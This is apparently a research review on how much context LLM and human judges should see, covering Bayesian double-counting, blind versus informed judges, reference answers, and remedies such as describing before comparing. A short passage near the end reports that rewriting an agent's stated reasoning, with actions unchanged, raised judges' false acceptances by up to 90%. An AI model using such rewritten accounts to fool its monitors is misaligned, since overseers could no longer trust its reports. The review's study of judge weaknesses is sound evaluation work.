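An evaluator needs the request to have any basis for a verdict, so even if almost any information can introduce bias, hiding as much as possible is not the solution. An evaluator who sees too little may still give verdicts that look competent.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a customer-support desk where a scripted agent handles refund requests correctly, then planted one fault in each of 300 copies of the agent's runs. Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. In one such kind, the agent pays a refund without checking that the customer is entitled to it, then sends the usual confirmation. A small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged the runs from the customer's request and the reply alone, and flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind.

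The judge flagged the faultless originals as often as the faulty versions because the text it read was identical, so its d′ was zero. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 faultless runs.

The instructions contributed to this. In a later run, the judge saw every step but had to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to. It flagged these faults 69 percentage points more often than the faultless originals, compared with 100 points when it had to check each step. The judge also didn't check everything it saw. Four sentences in the replies were invented promises, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that nobody had mentioned. The judge that had to check each step caught one of them every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts.

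Background information about a case can also help. Since the 1960s, radiologists have debated whether to read a patient's history before looking at the scan. Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, reviewed 16 studies in which the same people read the same tests both ways. Accuracy improved overall with the history, and no study found a significant fall. The gain was smaller with real histories than with made-up ones. Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?* describes Kehn Yapp and colleagues' later review of 22 studies. Performance improved with the history in 15 studies, did not change significantly in six, and got worse in one.

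A patient's history can help a radiologist in two ways. It can show where to look, which helps the radiologist get more out of the scan. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* lists a 1988 study of subtle fractures in which readers were significantly more accurate when the history pointed to a location. A history can also indicate how likely the disease was before the scan, which is how Yapp and colleagues explain most of the benefit. When the radiologist factors in that likelihood, the report includes information that isn't in the scan, and the doctor who receives the report may count that information again.

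### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose that 80 of every 100 fox pictures from an image model are good, so the odds that a picture is good are 4 to 1 before anyone looks at it. An evaluator opens one and finds a blur where the head should be. Such blurs appear in 8 of the 80 good pictures and 8 of the 20 bad ones, or 10% and 40%, so the blur favours "bad" by 4 to 1. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence:

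(4 : 1) × (1 : 4) = 1 : 1

Of the 16 pictures with a blur, 8 are good, so the evaluator correctly reports a 50% chance that the picture is good.

A developer who reads the report also knows that the model gets 80 pictures in 100 right. He takes "50%" to mean that the evaluator found no evidence either way in the picture, so he multiplies his odds of 4 to 1 by her 1 to 1 and concludes that the picture has an 80% chance of being good. The correct figure is 50%, because the evaluator had already weighed the blur against the model's record. The developer has counted that record twice, and the blur has no effect on his conclusion.

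The evaluator's 50% is the best available answer if she is deciding what to do with the picture herself. It misleads only if she reports it to someone who will then factor in the model's record himself. She should have left the record out for that reader and said that the picture looks four times as likely to be bad as good.

In *The role of prior probability in forensic assessments*, Thompson, Vuille and colleagues (2013) make the same distinction for forensic scientists. A coroner who must decide how someone died should use all the evidence, but an expert who reports to a jury should give only the strength of the scientific findings. They also warn against assuming even odds to stay neutral, as DNA analysts often do in paternity cases. That assumption would give an infertile man who was in space at the time of conception the same starting odds as any other candidate.

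#### When the report is only a pass or a fail

Most evaluators give a pass or a fail instead of odds, and one who uses the prior will accept work more readily. If the odds start at 4 to 1 in favour of "good" and she passes any picture that is more likely good than bad, she will fail a picture only when its appearance favours "bad" by more than 4 to 1. The table shows the effect on an evaluator with a d′ of 1.81, as in the earlier signal detection example, when 80% of the pictures are good.

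| | She ignores the 4 to 1 | She uses the 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion (c) | 0 | −0.77 |
| Good pictures accepted | 82% | 95% |
| Bad pictures accepted | 18% | 44% |
| Accuracy of the verdicts | 82% | 87% |
| What a pass is worth as evidence | 4.5 to 1 for "good" | 2.1 to 1 for "good" |
| What a fail is worth as evidence | 4.5 to 1 for "bad" | 12 to 1 for "bad" |

Using the prior makes her right more often, but each pass then provides less than half as much evidence. A developer who assumes she ignored the prior will expect about 5% of the passed pictures to be bad, when about 10% will be. Her fails provide more evidence than before, but that is of little help to someone worried about bad work getting through.

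Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, models the same problem in fingerprint examination, fitting the model to results from a large test of examiners. At the examiners' usual threshold, a declared match favours a common source by about 500 to 1. Lowering the threshold by a quarter of a standard deviation cuts this to about 250 to 1. So an examiner who lowers it after hearing other evidence against the suspect may be right more often but make the court's verdicts less reliable. Legal scholars call this the criminalist's paradox.

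The opposing view is that context makes decisions more accurate, and Thompson's own model shows when that could be true of a whole legal system. He counts a false conviction as ten times as bad as a false acquittal. The strictest threshold he tried gives the best overall results if 10% of suspects are guilty, and the most lenient does if 90% are, although an innocent suspect's chance of conviction then rises from 0.6% to 8.1%. Context would help only if examiners judged the rest of the case well, and they mostly hear about it from the police.

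A developer filtering training data may sensibly accept some leniency towards a model that is usually right, but that leniency makes no sense when the aim is to measure the model. A judge that passes doubtful pictures because the model usually succeeds will keep reporting a high success rate even after an update has made the model worse.

*New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* (2006) examined data from women with breast symptoms who had both a mammogram and an ultrasound scan. Readers who could see the mammogram seemed to interpret the ultrasound better, with an accuracy score 4.6% higher. But doctors use both tests, and when the researchers compared the accuracy of the two combined, it mattered much less whether the ultrasound reader had seen the mammogram, because most of the improvement had come from information the doctor already had.

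#### What the argument implies for the request

Thompson expresses the forensic idea of task-relevant information in terms of probability. Information is relevant if it changes how likely the evidence is, either when the hypothesis is true or when it is false. A user's request for pixel art is relevant because it makes a good picture much more likely to have jagged edges. Knowing that the model usually succeeds is not relevant, because it changes only how likely the picture is to be good before the evaluator looks at it.

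Whoever gives the verdict must have the request, because it defines the hypothesis. But if the question is whether a fresh viewer would see a fox, the request gives the evaluator an expectation that the fresh viewer won't have. The evaluator therefore does better without the request when working out what the picture looks like.

### Judging with and without the source

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) reports the most extensive test of what a judge needs to see. Both arms used the same model as the judge, with the same judging instructions. The "informed" judge saw everything the output had to respect, such as a source document or the user's instruction, and the "blind" judge did not.

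In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not give enough information to say. The blind judge reviewed this cautious reply three times and found nothing wrong. The informed judge saw that one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

What the blind judge lacked depended on the dataset, which makes the word easy to misread.

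| Dataset and task | What the blind judge saw | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact, checking claims | The claim | The document |
| HaluEval, answering questions | The question and the answer | The supporting facts |
| IFEval, following instructions (single verdicts) | The response and a list of possible kinds of constraint | The instruction |
| IFEval, following instructions (feedback experiment) | The response | The instruction and the list |
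| GSM8K, arithmetic (feedback experiment) | The worked solution | The problem |

A blinded assessor in a clinical trial doesn't know which treatment the patient received but can still examine the patient. Kumar and colleagues' blind judge isn't given the evidence, and sometimes isn't given the task either. Their results are therefore little evidence against hiding a maker's name or an earlier verdict.

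Kumar and colleagues scored three judges on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact that people had already checked. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

Using a better judge didn't make up for withholding the document when the task was to decide whether that document supported a claim. Without the document, Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 0.012 higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it cost 10 to 17 times as much. Seeing the source helped much less on dialogues, where it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639. When the judge checked translations from English into German and Russian, seeing the English original lowered the share of errors it found by 7 to 11 points.

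#### Separating the inputs

In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues took 166 answers to questions and varied four things in every combination: whether the question was included, whether the source was included, whether a typed list of requirements was included, and whether the judge was a language model or a simpler program that checks if one text follows from another. They measured each input's contribution by its Shapley value, which is the average difference the input makes over every possible order of adding the inputs.

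For the language model, showing the source accounted for the whole gain in detection, raising the share of errors found by 32 percentage points. Stating the requirements reduced false alarms the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer. Showing the question improved neither detection nor false alarms. This breakdown is less certain than it appears, because the researchers calculated it after their prediction of a different result with all four inputs had failed. The false-alarm figure is also based on only 33 error-free answers.

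On HaluEval, seeing the question made a judge without the supporting facts less accurate. It flagged 54% of the correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it saw only the answer. Its balanced accuracy was 0.645 with the question and 0.790 without. These figures imply that seeing the question made the judge worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ fell from about 1.6 to 0.85) and also stricter (c rose from about 0 to 0.5).

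Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to generate its own answer and then reject others. That would be a form of confirmation bias, and it would make an evaluator who knows the request too harsh, like the code reviewers who rejected correct programs. But the two prompts also differed in wording. A judge can't determine whether "1987" is correct without the question, so a score of 0.790 probably means that the wrong answers in this dataset read differently from the right ones. A judge that relies on style instead of checking facts would fail on wrong answers written in the same style as right ones.

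### When a correct answer misleads the judge

Developers often have a reference answer and may give it to the judge, hoping to make its verdicts more reliable. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 310 news summaries, in which a judge had to find the sentences with factual errors.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Correct sentences flagged | Precision (share of flags that were right) | Balanced accuracy |
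|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| A correct reference summary | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| The article | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| The article and the reference summary | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Adding the reference summary removed 82% of the precision that the article had provided. A summary leaves out most of the article, and two good summaries may leave out different things. Suppose an article reports that a flood damaged 300 homes and that the mayor resigned. If the reference mentions only the homes, it doesn't support a true sentence about the mayor. The judge could find that support in the article but seems to have relied on the reference, perhaps because comparing two summaries is easier.

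The result was different for questions with one correct answer. On HaluEval, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.852 when given the supporting facts and 0.919 when given the reference answer instead. Part of this advantage is automatic, because a correct answer often repeats the reference. Each of these two findings comes from one dataset and one judge, though the researchers ran both three times with similar results.

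A fuller reference may help when a response can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. In *ContextRL*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) give their judging model a complete worked solution instead of just the final answer, so that it can spot such responses. They point out that a worked solution includes the final answer, so it can't leave more uncertainty about whether a response is correct than the answer alone would. This is true of a judge that uses its information perfectly, but the news summaries show that a real judge can do worse when given more information.

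A judge may also ignore the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, swapped correct reference answers for wrong ones to test whether judges would still grade by the reference. On science questions with a randomly chosen replacement, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected answers that matched the new reference. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A sensible user may want the judge to ignore an absurd reference, but needs it to follow the reference if the facts have changed since the judge's training.

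Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, address a different risk, that a judge may credit a response with an answer the judge got from somewhere else. They train a model to answer questions about images. Where a program can check an answer, a language model first extracts it from the response without seeing the reference answer, which it might otherwise copy. The program then compares the extracted answer with the reference. For criteria that need judgment, a language model sees the reference but not the image, because it might otherwise work out the answer from the image and assume the response contains it. In their tests, these restrictions and the program's checks together reduced false acceptances.

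### What happens when a system acts on the verdict

A bad verdict does more damage if someone changes the work because of it. Kumar and colleagues had language models revise their own answers after reading a judge's report, then scored the revisions without a judge. On IFEval, a program checked whether 1,080 responses met constraints such as a word limit. For comparison, the researchers also told the models to revise without a report, or gave them a list of the actual failures.

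| | IFEval, constraints met | HaluEval, answers correct | GSM8K, solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| After a blind judge's report | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| After an informed judge's report | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| After an instruction to revise, no report | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| After a report of the actual failures | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the blind judge's reports were worse than no report. With the reports, the models fixed 90 constraints and broke 331, while models told only to revise fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331, and the other 146 were side effects of changes made elsewhere. In a smaller run of three rounds, the share of constraints met fell each round, from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

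The judge in this experiment saw neither the instruction nor the list of possible constraints. A more realistic version hid only the constraints, as might happen if a developer puts them in a system prompt that the judge never receives. Across 300 responses, the share of constraints met still fell by 8 points.

The results on the other datasets were less clear-cut. On HaluEval, the blind judge's reports did about as much harm as the bare instruction to revise. On arithmetic, that instruction did by far the most harm, perhaps because a model that has already solved a problem correctly treats it as a sign of a mistake. The informed judge's reports didn't improve the arithmetic either, but reports from a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, did.

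All three researchers work at the company Hosho. They kept their predictions in a private repository, so readers can't check when they wrote them. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the bar they had set and 50 went in the expected direction. Reporting so many failures counts in their favour, and most of the failures don't affect the comparisons above. The contrast between blind and informed judges held up in several datasets, but others need to replicate the results on reference answers and separate inputs.

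### What to reveal, and when

An agent's record can contain both useful and misleading information. It contains the steps the agent took, which Mohammadi's judge needed to see, but often also the agent's own account of its reasoning. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), researchers rewrote that account while leaving the actions and their results unchanged, and this alone raised judges' false acceptances by up to 90%. A developer could remove the reasoning and keep the actions, but this would also remove useful information. Mohammadi cites work in which monitors that read a model's reasoning far outperformed monitors that saw only its actions and outputs.

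A maker's reputation and an earlier verdict can also be good evidence. The double-counting argument is a reason to withhold them from an evaluator whose report should be independent and give them to the final decision-maker, who can weigh them once. If the evaluator is also the decision-maker, she can look at them after recording what she found in the work.

The timings in the table rest mostly on these arguments, since few of the experiments compared one order of presentation with another.

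| Information | What it is needed for | Harm that researchers have measured | When to reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Knowing what counts as success | With the question, a judge without the facts flagged 54% of correct answers, against 20% without it | After the evaluator has described the work, but before the verdict |
| Source material | Checking facts, steps and constraints | A judge found 7 to 11 points fewer errors in two sets of translations | With the request |
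| Reference answer | Checking tasks that have one right answer | Beside a news article, it raised false alarms from 31% to 70% | After the evaluator has noted the answer given; not as evidence on open-ended tasks |
| Maker's identity | Nothing, when judging the work itself | An "own work" label raised scores by 0.43 points on a 7-point scale, compared with an "other model" label | After the verdict, if at all |
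| Maker's explanation | Finding evidence that is easy to miss | It lowered the criterion by about 0.4, so judges accepted more wrong answers | After a first verdict, as a set of claims to check |
| Earlier verdict | Combining opinions in a final decision | False notes from an expert reversed 11% to 38% of correct verdicts | After the evaluator has recorded her own verdict |

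## Which procedures reduce the bias, and at what cost?

An evaluator who has read the request can't look at the picture as if she hadn't. The surest way to get a description that the request hasn't influenced is therefore to have a second evaluator describe the picture without seeing the request.

### Describing before comparing

The describer sees only the picture and writes down what it shows and how sure she is of each detail. The comparer sees the description and the request, but not the picture, and notes which requirements the description meets, contradicts or leaves open. If the describer has written "an orange oval, perhaps a sausage, in a brown tube", the comparer can't look at the picture and decide that the oval is the curve of a back.

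The main weakness is that the describer doesn't know which details matter. She may write "a fox in a hollow log" and never mention its eyes, so the comparer can't tell whether it is asleep. He will reject good pictures if he counts the omission as a failure, and pass bad ones if he doesn't. He can send her a question, but "Is the fox asleep?" suggests the answer, while "What are its eyes doing?" gives away much less. She may also overlook a fifth leg, because the procedure removes only the expectation that comes from the request, and anyone who recognises a fox still expects four legs.

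A single describer may also mistake a good picture of a fox for a dog. With ten describers, a developer can report, for example, that seven saw a fox, which is close to what the user wants to know. But this takes ten descriptions and a comparison instead of one verdict.

In *ScoreDial*, Tang, Ishii and colleagues (2026) used a simpler version of this division of labour. Their system draws pictures with a requested amount of some quality, such as how translucent a bar of soap looks. Fifteen people rated 40 soap pictures from 1 to 7 for translucency without seeing the amount requested, and the researchers then compared the ratings with the requests. Each rater saw eight of the pictures twice, to check consistency. The requested amount accounted for 79% of the variation in the pictures' average ratings. In a parallel study of how slip-resistant tyre treads looked, it accounted for 67%.

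This worked because the raters needed to know which quality to look at but not how much of it to expect. Many requests can be divided in the same way. For example, an evaluator asked "What animal is this, if any?" knows to look for an animal but not which one was requested. Tang and colleagues had no group that saw the requested amount, so their study shows that such ratings are practical but not how much bias they prevented.

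Another option is to ask about different qualities separately. Mun, Cho and Ok (2026), in *EPIC*, had 25 volunteers compare pairs of pictures, first on visual quality "without considering prompt alignment" and then on the match to the request. But the request was on the same screen, so volunteers could read it before answering either question. Moving the request to a later screen would have taken almost no effort.

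Mun and colleagues also had the model Q-Align rate visual quality without the request. It rated their system's pictures significantly lower than those of two of the four rival methods, while the volunteers showed no significant preference in any comparison. Knowing the request may have made the volunteers more lenient, but they also leaned slightly towards the same two rivals, so they may just have been less consistent than the model.

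Neither study compares grades given with and without a prior description. Yu and colleagues' method of extracting an answer before comparing it with the reference reduced false acceptances, but they tested it together with other changes, so their results don't isolate the benefit of describing first either.

### Committing to a standard

Before looking at the work, the evaluator writes down what each requirement means and, where there is an exact answer, what the output should be. She may change this later, but she records the old wording, the new wording, the reason, and which earlier verdicts she has to revisit. A bad reason is easy to spot when written out, as it would be in this entry: "'Asleep' meant eyes closed; from picture 20 it means lying down. Reason: most of the pictures have open eyes."

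For people, the best evidence is the hiring experiment in which discrimination disappeared once participants had committed to their criteria. For models, the evidence is less direct. Mun and colleagues' system turns each request into a list of checks, such as the number, colour and position of objects, before it starts drawing, and keeps that list fixed while it draws and edits up to 32 pictures. Another system, RAISE, revises its checklist as it goes, so one mistaken judgment can change the standard for later pictures.

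On 800 requests, Mun and colleagues' system scored 71.5% on a measure of whether a picture meets every requirement at once, and RAISE scored 52.2%. The two systems also differ in the tools they use to check pictures and in how they decide whether to edit a picture or start again, so the fixed list may explain little of the gap. On 600 other requests in more natural language, RAISE scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

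A fixed list keeps any mistakes it contains. Another model audited the lists and rated 98% of them complete and accurate for the 800 requests, which follow patterns like "two stone motorcycles behind six green rabbits", but only 73.5% for 200 more varied requests. For the other 26.5%, the system would have judged every picture against a faulty list, so an evaluator needs to be able to correct the list, as long as she logs the correction.

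#### Writing the evidence down before the verdict

Proof-Before-Preference, a procedure from Tapwal and colleagues, applies the same idea to evidence. A judge comparing two summaries first writes a short note on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each, citing passages from the source. It then scores the summaries using only these notes, which it can no longer edit, and a weighted total of the scores decides the ranking.

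Tapwal and colleagues report that a procedure that locks the judge's notes made verdicts and explanations markedly more stable when they changed the labels on the summaries. More stable verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate, since a judge that called every pair a tie would be perfectly stable. If the judge can see the labels while writing its notes, they may also affect which passages it cites, and locking the notes would then preserve the bias. Hiding the labels until the notes are complete would be safer. The procedure also takes three steps, while an ordinary judge takes one.

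### Letting tests decide

An evaluator's expectations matter much less when automated tests can settle the question. Jin and Chen used such tests to correct code reviewers that rejected too many correct programs. Their filter acts only when a reviewer rejects a program and proposes a fix. It runs both versions on the existing tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the request.

| Original program | Proposed fix | What the filter does |
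|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accepts the program, because the fix was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Accepts the program, because the fix broke it |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Goes back to the existing tests and asks the reviewer again, up to twice |

Averaged over five models, the filter greatly reduced false rejections.

| Collection | False rejections before | After | False acceptances before | After |
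|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

The filter can only overturn rejections, so it can't catch a faulty program that the reviewer has accepted. If the tests miss a fault, it may also let through a program that the reviewer had rightly rejected. Jin and Chen think this happened most on QuixBugs, where the tests are often shallow.

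The large improvement is partly due to the experiment's design. The correct programs came with tests that they should pass, so a developer with the same tests could have run them without asking the reviewer. The filter is more useful when the existing tests cover only part of the request, but then it depends more on the extra tests, which a model wrote and may have got wrong. It also requires writing those tests and running two programs on them.

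Automatic checks of pictures are less dependable. An older checker from the GenEval benchmark rejected 227 pictures made by Mun and colleagues' system, sometimes because it failed to detect an object such as a toothbrush. GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of the 227 met the requirements. GPT-5.5 was told what each picture should contain, which may have made it too lenient, but it is unlikely to have been wrong about most of them.

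### Warning the judge

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the judge's instructions. Brown and colleagues tested four remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6, using an expert note that always contradicted the judge's original verdict. A harmful flip turns a correct verdict into a wrong one, and a helpful flip corrects a wrong one.

| Remedy | What it does | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Approximate accuracy |
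|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The judge reads the note | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Warning | One line says that earlier reviews may be unreliable and that the judge should reach its own conclusion | 5% | 12% | 74% |
| Cited evidence | The judge works out the requirements itself and passes the work only if it can cite evidence for each | 16% | 19% | 68% |
| Learned skill | The judge gets short advice, drawn from its own past runs, on checking claims and following the literal request | 8% | 13% | 72% |
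| Second look at failures | A second pass, without tools, overturns a "fail" that cites no specific fault | 16% | 29% | 70% |

The last column is calculated from the flip rates and the judge's accuracy without a note, which was about 75%. With the warning, for example, the judge changes 5% of its correct verdicts to wrong ones, which lowers accuracy by 3.7 points, and corrects 12% of its wrong ones, which raises it by 3.0 points, so accuracy falls to about 74%. No remedy gives higher accuracy than leaving out the note, and requiring cited evidence gives slightly lower accuracy than keeping the note with no remedy. The judge had already read the note when it worked out the requirements, so it may have chosen an interpretation that fit the note.

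Brown and colleagues conclude that no remedy removes the bias. This is probably true of the weaker remedies, but the 5% that remains with the warning may be mostly chance, since their experiment had no repeat run without a note. However, they wrote the warning knowing what kind of cue the judge would see, and a developer who doesn't know that would probably get less from it. They also tested the remedies only on Sonnet, the judge least affected by the note.

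#### What the warning gives up

Helpful flips fell along with harmful ones because the warning told the judge to distrust every note, including true ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the reviewer is right. Suppose that the reviewer is right with probability q, that the reviewer and the judge make mistakes independently, and that the flip rates stay as in the table. The warning prevents harmful flips among the 75% of verdicts that were correct and loses helpful ones among the 25% that were wrong. The gain equals the loss when

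0.75 × (0.18 − 0.05) × (1 − q) = 0.25 × (0.30 − 0.12) × q

which gives q ≈ 0.68. The warning helps if the reviewer is right less than about 68% of the time, and does harm otherwise.

If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the judge is about 80% accurate without the warning and 77% accurate with it. But a developer who trusted the reviewer that much would do better to use the reviewer's verdict directly.

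Brown and colleagues would prefer a judge that reads the note, checks it, and changes its verdict only if the check supports the note. About a third of the helpful flips came from better investigation of this kind. A third of 30% is 10%, close to the 12% that remained after the warning, but we can't tell from these totals whether the flips that remained were the ones that came from better investigation.

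#### Caution, and solving the problem first

A misleading explanation is harder to ignore than a bare verdict because it contains claims about the picture. Cai and colleagues tested five prompts on ten judges that read persuasive explanations for right and wrong answers. Of the two best prompts, one told the judge to decide conservatively, and the other told it to work out its own answer before judging. The d′ and c values below are calculated from the average rates.

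| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% | 0.51 | −0.50 |
| Explanation, ordinary prompt | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0.52 | −0.95 |
| Explanation, "be conservative" | 30.4% | 14.3% | 0.55 | −0.79 |
| Explanation, answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% | 0.51 | −0.86 |

The 25% and 13% improvements in rejecting wrong answers that Cai and colleagues report are relative; the absolute rises are 6 and 3 percentage points. The caution prompt undid about a third of the shift in the criterion and also made judges reject more right answers. Leaving out the explanation undoes the whole shift, and its only drawback is that the judge loses any useful evidence the explanation points to.

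Two small Gemma models account for nearly three quarters of the gain from the prompt urging caution. The other eight judges gained only about 2 points on average, and two of them rejected slightly fewer wrong answers. The other three prompts, including two meant to make the judge aware of the explanation or of persuasion, changed the average by less than a point. Developers therefore have to test such a prompt on the judge that will use it.

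Having the judge answer the question first commits it to an answer before it reads someone else's argument. This requires an extra answer, and it works only if the judge can solve the problem. A judge that gets the answer wrong may reject a correct one because it differs from the judge's own.

Asking models to reason more didn't help. When Cai and colleagues had six open models reason step by step before their verdicts, the average rating of wrong answers that came without explanations rose from 0.56 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

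### Looking for a rival explanation

Some prompts tell an evaluator what to look for instead of warning it what to ignore. Jhaveri and colleagues adapted two such prompts from research on people and tested them on the number game, in which a model has to discover a hidden rule. The "opposites" prompt tells the model to pick a property of its last set of numbers and propose a set with the opposite property, such as a decreasing set after 2, 4, 6. The "dual-goal" prompt, based on the DAX and MED version of the task, tells the model to find one rule for each class.

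Jhaveri and colleagues report that the prompts raised the success rate from 42% to 56% on average. That average fits only the six models that wrote out long reasoning. The other five did much worse, and the dual-goal prompt lowered the success rate of three of them.

| Models | Ordinary prompt | Opposites | Dual-goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with long reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without | 19% | 25% | 13% |

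Perhaps a model without room to reason loses track when it has to follow two rules at once. Both procedures also lengthened the reasoning. For the five reasoning models with a recorded length, the average rose from about 1,200 tokens per turn to 1,400 with opposites and 1,660 with dual goals.

The researchers also trained models on behaviour these prompts had produced, so that the models would no longer need prompting. They report that the trained models did better in a second discovery game and corrected more of their own mistakes in mathematics.

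None of this measures the effect on judging. A code reviewer could use the dual-goal idea by writing down a second account of what the program might be doing, then choosing an input for which the two accounts imply different outputs. For "return the second largest number", the accounts might be "ignores duplicates" and "counts duplicates". Both give 7 for the input [7, 2, 9], but for [5, 5, 3] the first gives 3 and the second gives 5.

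### Measuring the bias in one's own evaluation

These results vary so much between judges and tasks that a developer can't safely rely on a figure from someone else's experiment. To measure the bias directly, the developer needs a set of good and bad artifacts whose correct verdicts are already known. For code, thorough tests can supply the verdicts. For a picture, if the question is whether a fresh viewer would see a fox, the verdicts should come from several people who haven't read the request.

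The same evaluator then judges the artifacts under different conditions, or arms.

| Arm | What the evaluator has to do | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| True request | Say whether the work satisfies it | Accuracy, d′ and c in normal use |
| True request, repeated | The same again | How many verdicts change by chance |
| No request | Say what the picture shows, or what the program will return | How the work looks without the expectation |
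| True request, description only | Answer the same question after reading the request | Whether the request changed that reading |
| Swapped request | Say whether the work satisfies a different request | Whether the evaluator applies the standard it was given |

Evaluators who haven't seen the request can't judge whether the work passes, but they can describe it. A comparer can then check their descriptions against the request and give verdicts. The same comparer can also check descriptions from evaluators who had read the request, without knowing which are which. The two sets of verdicts then differ only in what the describers knew, so any difference in d′ and c is the effect of that knowledge on the descriptions. This is also a direct test of describing the work before reading the request. Comparing that procedure with ordinary one-step grading would be simpler, but it would mix the removal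 of bias with the loss of details that descriptions leave out.

Swapping the request needs more care because it changes the correct verdict on a good fox picture. A high flip rate on such pictures is therefore a good sign, and a developer who kept the old correct verdicts would mark a perfect judge wrong on every one of them. The swap reveals bias most clearly when the work satisfies neither request. If fresh viewers see only an orange oval in a picture, the picture should fail both as a fox in a log and as a hot dog in a bun. An evaluator that accepts it as both is using the request to decide what the picture shows.

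To measure the effect of a cue, such as an earlier reviewer's verdict, the developer adds it to the true request. The cue doesn't change the correct verdict, so if verdicts change more often than they do when the judge repeats the evaluation without it, the excess is due to the cue. In a hypothetical test where 6% of verdicts change on a repeat and 15% change when the cue is added, the cue accounts for roughly 9 percentage points.

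Every arm should present the artifacts in random order. A model should start each judgment in a new session, and a person shouldn't judge the same artifact in two arms, because she would remember the earlier request. The report should give the flip rate in each direction, the shares of good and bad artifacts accepted, and d′ and c, each with its margin of error.

#### How many artifacts are enough?

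Suppose a developer wants to detect a rise in false acceptances from 30% to 45%, the change in the earlier signal detection example. She accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size (the power). If different artifacts go into each arm, the number of bad artifacts per arm is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

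where p₁ is 0.30, p₂ is 0.45, and p̄ is their average, 0.375. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% level and the 80% power. The top line works out at about 3.65 and the bottom at 0.0225, so n is 163 after rounding up.

Only bad artifacts count towards this number, because a good one can't produce a false acceptance. If one artifact in five is bad, she needs about 815 artifacts per arm unless she can select bad ones deliberately. Smaller effects take far more artifacts to detect, with a rise from 30% to 35% requiring about 1,377 bad ones per arm.

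Having a model judge the same artifacts in both arms usually reduces the number of artifacts needed. If 19% of the bad artifacts go from rejected to accepted and 4% go the other way, the acceptance rate again rises by 15 points, and the calculation for paired verdicts gives about 78 bad artifacts. Judging each artifact several times helps to measure chance variation, but 16 artifacts judged ten times can't replace 160 different ones, because a judge may make the same mistake about the same artifact every time.

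She also needs good artifacts to calculate d′ and c. With 163 good and 163 bad artifacts in each of two independent arms, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.25 for the change in c and about ±0.50 for the change in d′. A study of this size could clearly detect a 0.40 shift in c toward leniency but still miss a substantial drop in d′, the judge's ability to tell good work from bad.
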